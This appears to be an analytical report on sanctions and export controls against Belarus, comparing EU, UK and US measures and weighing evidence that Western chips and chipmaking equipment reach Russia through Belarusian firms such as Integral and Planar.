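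Charter97's *Eight Countries Imposed Sanctions Against The Belarusian Regime* (2025) reported that the same eight had joined the EU's July 2025 round. The Brussels Times' *Belarus faces tougher isolation as more nations back EU-led sanctions* (2026) reported that a group of non-EU countries also backed the April 2026 decision. Alignment should mean that a Belarusian buyer finds it no easier to get a server from Norway or Montenegro than from Germany, but it is a political promise, and each government still has to write the measures into its own law.

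Switzerland is not among the eight. It has its own Belarus ordinance and decides which EU measures to adopt, usually after some delay and sometimes with changes. A Swiss cloud company with a Belarusian state customer therefore has to check the Swiss text, and cannot assume that an EU ban dated 25 November 2025 took effect in Switzerland on the same day.

### The British rules

When it left the EU, the UK wrote its own law, the Republic of Belarus (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019. The regulations at first restricted mainly arms, equipment for internal repression and tools for intercepting communications. In July 2022 ministers added dual-use goods, equipment and technology for quantum computing, and "critical-industry" goods, a category that includes many electronic components, computers and telecommunications items. An amendment in June 2023 added machinery and other goods.

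The UK's rules affect chip sellers in much the same way as the EU's. A British dealer needs a licence to send either the desktop processors or the H100 server to Minsk and is unlikely to get one. The rules apply to anyone in the UK and to British citizens and companies abroad, and a serious breach can lead to prison.

British law was narrower on services. At the end of 2025 the Belarus regulations had no counterpart to the EU's ban on AI services and did not require exporters to use a "no Belarus" clause. In April 2025 the UK banned the supply of several kinds of business and industrial software to Russia, but did not then extend the ban to Belarus. A London company, unlike a Paris one, could therefore sell a Belarusian ministry access to a language model if the ministry was not under an asset freeze and the service did not transfer controlled technology. The British controls on quantum computing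 are wider than the EU's ban on quantum services in that they apply to private buyers as well as the state, but they cover equipment and technology, not time on a machine in Britain. The UK often follows EU measures some months later, so a supplier relying on these differences should check for newer amendments.

### What the United States has lifted

US sanctions relief began with talks over prisoners. In June 2025 Belarus freed 14 people after Keith Kellogg, then a US envoy, visited Minsk. One was Siarhei Tsikhanouski, a blogger jailed after he tried to run against Lukashenko in 2020. His wife, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, ran in his place and now leads the opposition in exile.

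The United States then began explicitly exchanging sanctions relief for prisoner releases. In September 2025 Belarus released 52 prisoners, and the United States eased its sanctions on the state airline, Belavia. In December Belarus released another 123, including the Nobel peace laureate Ales Bialiatski and the opposition politician Maria Kalesnikava, and the United States agreed to lift sanctions on potash, a fertiliser ingredient and one of the country's most valuable exports. The relief continued in 2026, up to the delisting of Lakokraska and Bellesbumprom on 17 September.

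Only the Belavia deal clearly affected export controls, through the BIS letter on aircraft parts. BIS did not change the licence requirement for electronics, the policy of denial or the entry for Integral. Two months after the September 2026 delistings, it brought Belarusian customers under the new rule on remote access. At the end of 2026, it was no easier for a company in Minsk to get a server with AI chips than it had been before Belarus released the first prisoner.

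### The dispute over the relief

Donald Trump's administration and his envoy John Coale, who negotiated the larger prisoner releases, defend the policy mainly by pointing to its results. The three releases in June, September and December 2025 freed 189 people, some held for years without contact with their families. Earlier rounds of sanctions had not achieved this. Coale has also argued that Lukashenko's long relationship with Vladimir Putin makes him useful in talks on ending the war in Ukraine. Supporters of engagement add that if Belarus can trade only through Russia, it has to do what Moscow wants.

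The first of these arguments is much better supported than the last. Within a week of the December release, Lukashenko announced that Russia's nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile system had arrived in Belarus. Sanctions relief for potash and an airline may give him a little more room to bargain with Moscow, but it has not visibly weakened the military alliance that led to the technology controls.

Critics worry that the United States is making concessions to free prisoners whom Lukashenko can easily replace with new ones. If each release earns a concession, the government has a reason to keep imprisoning people. Belarusian courts continued to convict people on political charges during the talks, and the human rights group Viasna still counted more than a thousand political prisoners after the December release. Tsikhanouskaya has welcomed the American effort to free prisoners but wants the EU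 to keep its sanctions until repression stops more generally. She treats the two approaches as complementary, with the United States negotiating individual releases while the EU holds out for political change.

This division of labour works only while Belarus wants the EU's measures lifted, and the potash trade suggests that it does. Before 2022 Belarus exported most of its potash through the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda. EU law still closes that route, so American relief lets the state producer deal with more buyers but does not restore its cheapest route to the sea. Lukashenko therefore still has a reason to negotiate with the Europeans, even after the United States has given up much of its leverage over the industry.

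The EU's other objection is von der Leyen's point about a backdoor. The American relief has so far opened only a small gap for chips themselves. Payments are a more plausible weak point. If a Belarusian company or bank regains access to dollars, it can pay a supplier in Dubai or Hong Kong more easily, and the supplier may be less inclined to ask where the goods are going.

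## Do restricted chips reach Russia through Belarus?

Some restricted chips do reach Russia through Belarus, but the amounts that investigators have documented are tiny compared with what Russia gets through China. Over 22 months, Belarusian firms sold Russia about $400,000 worth of Western-made chips, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. Belarus matters more to the Russian arms industry as a manufacturer than as a reseller. The Belarusian chipmaker Integral alone sold Russia more than $130 million of its own chips in a little over two years.

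Reports of chips "going through Belarus" often mix up three different trades. A Minsk dealer may import a Texas Instruments chip and resell it in Moscow, which is transshipment in the ordinary sense. A Belarusian factory may fit a French gearbox to a machine that it sells to a Russian customer. Or the chipmaker Integral may make a chip in Minsk and send it to Russia. Western governments can try to stop the dealer by keeping the chip from leaving Europe or Taiwan. They cannot stop Integral's shipments, but they can make it harder for Integral to buy chemicals, spare parts and machines.

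### The Common High Priority List

Most of the trade research starts from the Common High Priority List, which covers goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew it up with the EU, Japan and the UK. It identifies goods by the six-digit customs codes that nearly all countries share. BIS published 38 codes in July 2023 and has since expanded the list to 50, adding goods such as bearings for heavy vehicles and antennas for navigation.

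The top tier consists of four codes for integrated circuits: processors and controllers (8542.31), memory (8542.32), amplifiers (8542.33) and other chips (8542.39). Lower tiers include other electronics and mechanical parts. In the UK government's version, the last tier covers computer-controlled machine tools and equipment for making and testing electronics.

The list helps exporters identify orders that need a closer look. The restrictions themselves come from other rules. A German distributor that gets a large order for goods under code 8542.31 from a new company in Central Asia should ask more questions than it would about an order for goods not on the list.

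Analysts use customs codes to compare trade before and after the invasion. If German processor exports to Russia collapse while those to one of Russia's neighbours jump, some of the neighbour's imports are probably going on to Russia. The method is crude because customs codes don't show a chip's performance. Code 8542.31 covers washing-machine controllers as well as far more powerful processors, so analysts can't use it to count AI chips.

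### What the trade figures show

Russia buys far fewer of these goods than before the war. In August 2023, Borman (2023), a senior BIS official, said in *Export Administration Regulations (EAR) Updates* that exports of key microelectronics to Russia had fallen by 60 per cent. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, has tracked the whole list since April 2026. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found in *Export Controls Have Reduced but Not Eliminated Russia’s Access to War-Critical Technology* that Russia's imports of listed goods had fallen by more than half in value, and that most of what remains comes through China.

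The KSE Institute found little evidence that Western goods were being diverted to Russia through the Eurasian Economic Union on a large scale, and the diversion it did find often went through Kazakhstan. The finding is more credible because the institute is in Kyiv and has no obvious reason to play down diversion. However, *Russia's Sanction Evasion Research 2025-2026*, a report from a Washington think tank, found that flows of some listed goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose in 2025, according to The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade*. Both findings can be true, because some routes can grow while the total stays small.

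Estimates of China's role are high and fairly consistent. The Vienna economics institute wiiw cites estimates that Russia's defence industry got 80 to 90 per cent of its chips and electronic components through China and Hong Kong over three years (*Russia is shifting its foreign trade massively towards China*). Bloomberg put China's share of Russia's sanctioned technology imports at 90 per cent, The Moscow Times (2026) reported. According to the Polish research centre OSW, Chinese customs data show $1.9 billion of listed goods going to Russia in the first half of 2025. If these shares are about right, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Central Asia, Belarus and all other sources together supply the remaining 10 to 20 per cent. There seems to be no reliable published figure for Belarus's share.

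A rise in the dollar value of trade is poor evidence that more parts are reaching Russia, because sellers have also raised their prices. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) reported a finding by Bank of Finland economists that Chinese exporters raised prices for controlled goods sold to Russia by an average of 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, against 9 per cent for similar goods sold elsewhere. Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings rose 76 per cent in dollars over that period but fell 13 per cent in volume, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. Turkish sellers also charged Russians a premium of 25 to 55 per cent.

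### Why the figures for Belarus are worse

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of listed goods entering Belarus before and after February 2022. Belarus has kept most of its detailed trade statistics secret since 2022. Russia stopped publishing its own, so researchers reconstruct Russian trade from its partners' records. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), which the Brussels think tank still updates, uses data from 38 countries that accounted for 80 per cent of Russia's trade, but Belarus is not among them.

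Western export data can fill part of the gap, because a chip that a German firm openly sends to Minsk appears in Germany's figures. But a smuggler will not declare Minsk as the destination. If a lorry leaves Poland with papers for Kazakhstan and unloads in Belarus, Polish statistics record an export to Kazakhstan. The EU's 2024 transit ban does not correct earlier figures. Chips are also hard to trace from Belarus into Russia, because there are no routine checks at the border.

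I therefore think the KSE finding is good evidence against a large, declared flow of Western chips through Belarus, but weaker evidence against a hidden one. Most of what is known about the hidden trade comes from leaked documents.

### Western chips resold by Belarusian traders

The best count comes from journalists working with the CyberPartisans, a hacker group opposed to Lukashenko. The Belarusian Investigative Center's *Bypassing sanctions, Belarus sells Western Microchips for Fighter Jets and Missiles* (2024) found that Belarusian companies sold Russia more than $125 million worth of chips between September 2022 and June 2024. Only about $400,000 of that was for Western-made chips, nearly 10,000 of them at an average of about $40 each. An Nvidia H100 AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

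A former deputy head of the Belarusian customs service owned one exporter, and other traders had links to businessmen close to Lukashenko. Reporters posing as customers called several firms. An employee at one explained how the firm could handle the import paperwork and resell the goods to a buyer in Belarus or Russia, and a man who said his company was in Minsk described ordering as "a mere formality". The companies, BIS and the European regulators did not answer the journalists' written questions.

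The $400,000 figure may be too low because the journalists seem to have counted chips by where they were made, and factories in Malaysia, Taiwan and China make many American-designed chips. The US foreign direct product rule can also cover those chips. Integral accounted for about $130 million of the roughly $165 million in chips that Belarus sent to Russia between March 2022 and June 2024, which leaves some $35 million from other sellers. Part of that could be Western designs made in Asia, but the published figures don't show how much.

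But the same investigation reported that a single Hong Kong supplier sent nearly 144,000 chips, including some from American brands, to one Russian buyer in 2023. That is about fourteen times the number of Western-made chips that the journalists traced through Belarus in 22 months.

Machines have also reached Russia through Belarus. In a 2026 investigation, the Belarusian Investigative Center used customs data to trace two German belt grinders, of a type used on turbine blades, that went from Belarus to a dealer in Smolensk, Russia, in September 2023. The EU had already banned their sale to Russia, but European firms could lawfully sell them to Belarus for more than a year after that ban, until the EU banned those sales too in July 2024. The dealer, whose customers include Russian arms makers, did not reply to questions, and its owners declined to comment.

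A case involving chipmaking equipment is less certain. C4ADS (2025), a Washington research group, examined a sanctioned Russian chipmaker's import of a used American plasma etching tool, which cuts circuit patterns into silicon. Russian trade records show such a tool leaving Taiwan, with a Belarusian company as the payee. Other customs records show that company delivering a tool of the same weight to the chipmaker a few weeks later. C4ADS concludes that the tool may have passed through Belarus, but says it cannot establish who sent it from Taiwan.

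### Planar and its European parts

Planar is a state-owned company in Minsk that makes machines for chip factories. In August 2026 several news sites reported that it was evading sanctions. The reports are based on documents published by BelPol, a group of former Belarusian security officers in exile. Nasha Niva's *BelPol uncovered another sanctions circumvention scheme in the interests of OJSC "Planar"* describes the purchase of a Slovak-made industrial inspection camera and gearboxes from a French manufacturer through a firm in Hrodna that sells roofing and road materials. Reform.news gives the same account.

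BlackSeaNews, which reported the story third-hand, says the documents include contracts signed and stamped by both parties. It also calls the Belarusian defence sector the main hub through which Russian arms makers get banned Western parts, but evidence about a camera and some gearboxes is not enough to support that claim. The contracts are evidence that Planar bought European components through an unlikely middleman. The news reports do not show when the parts entered Belarus or whether the manufacturers knew where they were going, and they include no reply from Planar.

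Planar's sales to Russia are better documented and much larger. BelPol also obtained contracts under which Planar supplied dozens of machines to Kremniy El, a chipmaker in Bryansk, Russia, between 2022 and 2025. One contract covered four machines for $3.9 million, according to Nasha Niva's *Belarusian 'Planar' Equipment Destroyed During Missile Strike on Bryansk Enterprise* (2026). BelPol claims that a missile strike in 2026 destroyed several million dollars' worth of this equipment, but that is harder to check than the sales.

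The United States put Planar on its financial sanctions list in December 2023. The EU followed in March 2025, saying that Planar supplies microelectronics components for military hardware such as drones, according to Lursoft's *Lists of sanctions*. A listing makes it riskier for a European firm to deal with Planar directly, which may be why Planar turned to a roofing company.

### Integral, which makes its own chips

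Integral is a different problem for the West because Russia wants the chips that Integral itself makes. Their designs are old, but missiles do not need modern processors. The Belarusian Investigative Center's *Deadly chips* (2025), produced with the Organised Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, found that Integral shipped more than 6 million chips to Russia between March 2022 and June 2024. These shipments made up about 80 per cent of Belarus's chip sales to Russia by value.

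There is strong evidence that these chips end up in weapons. Photographs of circuit boards from Russian missiles show Integral's trademark, and Ukraine's security service told the journalists it had found the company's chips in the remains of a Kalibr cruise missile. An anonymous Ukrainian serviceman estimated that Integral makes half the chips in Iskander and Kh-101 missiles, but this is weaker evidence because it rests on one person's examination of wreckage.

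The war has been very profitable for the company. Its net profit reached about $50 million in 2023, eleven times its 2022 profit and forty times its 2021 profit. Sanctions probably helped, since Russian arms makers that could no longer buy easily from the West had more reason to buy from Minsk.

But Integral still needs Western supplies. State television footage from 2024 showed German, Swiss, British, Japanese and American equipment in its plant, though the equipment may have arrived before 2022. The journalists also used customs records to trace high-purity hydrogen chloride, a gas for treating silicon wafers, from Germany through intermediaries in Kazakhstan and Russia. Dates and weights matched from one shipment to the next, and some documents for supposedly Kazakh gas carried a German brand name.

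The companies disputed this. The German trader said it obeyed the law and had stopped all business with Belarus. One of the Russian suppliers said it made the gas itself and had never imported any from the EU. The journalists asked Integral for comment but published no answer. They also withdrew a claim that Integral had evaded sanctions by buying small electric motors, after the German manufacturer said the part numbers were partly wrong and the motors might be counterfeit.

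The most useful document on the controls' effect is a leaked letter from inside Rostec, Russia's state arms group. It names Integral among the chip suppliers that struggle to guarantee deliveries because they depend on imported materials and chemicals. Integral had this problem even while making record profits.

### Sanctions listings and prosecutions

Governments have relied mainly on sanctions lists. In June 2026 the EU listed Izovac, a Minsk maker of vacuum equipment for electronics factories, because it and its subsidiaries had supplied Russian military contractors with about $200 million of goods, according to Interfax. A year earlier C4ADS had found nearly $10 million in shipments from two Izovac affiliates to Russian defence firms. The EU's figure may cover more companies, customers and years, but the EU did not explain the difference in its published reason for the listing.

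C4ADS's *BIC Investigation Reveals $1.2 Billion Belarusian Weapons Supply Network* summarises a later study by the same Belarusian journalists. They identified 58 Belarusian companies that sold goods worth more than $1.2 billion to Russian arms makers between February 2022 and August 2025. Only 29 of these companies were under Western sanctions. Most of the money, over $875 million, went to Peleng, a sanctioned company that makes sights and other optical systems for tanks. The journalists also found Western components moving from Russia to Belarusian suppliers, although the controls on Belarus were meant to stop them moving from Belarus to Russia.

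In September 2026, BelPol reported that Contactmodule, an unsanctioned Minsk company, builds control panels for Russian air-defence systems with parts from Texas Instruments and STMicroelectronics, according to Pozirk's *BelPol flags another Russian-linked Belarusian defense company not subject to sanctions* (2026).

Court cases are rarer. In August 2026 an Austrian court convicted Belarusians of supplying equipment worth €3.3 million to the Russian defence industry, BlackSeaNews reported. The next month Lithuania expelled 22 Belarusian employees of an EU-listed technology company as a threat to national security, but this was an immigration measure and isn't evidence of diversion. The US Commerce Department has fined six firms a total of $5.6 million since January 2025 over exports to Russia by any route, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026).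 The article also reports that a Russian drone brought down near Kyiv contained American chips dated March 2026. If the date is right, the chips reached the battlefield at most eight months after they were made, but their route is unknown.

### Belarusian chipmaking and computing power

Russia and Belarus now want to make more of the equipment themselves. Russian firms are developing nine machines with Planar, mostly for producing photomasks, the patterned glass plates used to print circuits onto silicon. CNews's *Россия строит суверенную линейку оборудования для производства чипов вместе с белорусами* (2026) takes the list from a presentation by an official at Russia's industry ministry. The most advanced machines named are for 90 to 65 nanometre chips, a level leading manufacturers reached about twenty years ago. The machines Planar sold to Bryansk work at 800 nanometres, which was advanced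 around 1990. Nvidia's H100 is made with a 4-nanometre-class process, so neither country is close to making a comparable AI chip.

Presidents Putin and Lukashenko presented their countries' cooperation as a success when they met near Moscow on 29 August 2026. Putin said that it was expanding into microelectronics and drew on Belarus's Soviet-era expertise. Lukashenko said that trade had grown by at least 12 per cent and that modern electronics made up a large share of it, according to Pozirk's *Łukašenka: Russia needs Belarusian microchips* (2026). He added that his officials still had to "crunch the numbers", and his claims are hard for others to check because the trade statistics are secret. BlackSeaNews also reported a fire at Integral's Minsk site on 24 July, but it is unclear how much production was lost.

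Russia and Belarus also coordinate their response to sanctions. On 25 November 2026 their foreign ministers signed a joint programme for 2027 to 2029. According to *Moscow and Minsk Coordinate on Sanctions* (Teige, 2026), Russia's Sergey Lavrov said the programme gives particular attention to countering Western sanctions. This coordination makes Minsk less likely to police the resale of chips to Russia, regardless of any deal it makes with Washington over prisoners.

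China is the obvious alternative supplier for Belarus, as it is for Russia. Integral already buys some equipment from Chinese firms. Researchers should be able to count chip exports to Belarus using Chinese customs data, but the main published studies concentrate on Russia.

Even less is known about AI computing. Belarus has some history in the field. A supercomputer built in Minsk under a joint programme with Russia ranked 98th in the world in 2004. There seems to be no reliable public count of the AI chips now in the country, whether Nvidia processors bought before the controls, smuggled ones or Chinese substitutes. None of the investigations described here reports AI chips passing through Belarus to Russia, but such shipments would be easy to miss because a few dozen processors worth a million dollars fit in a van.
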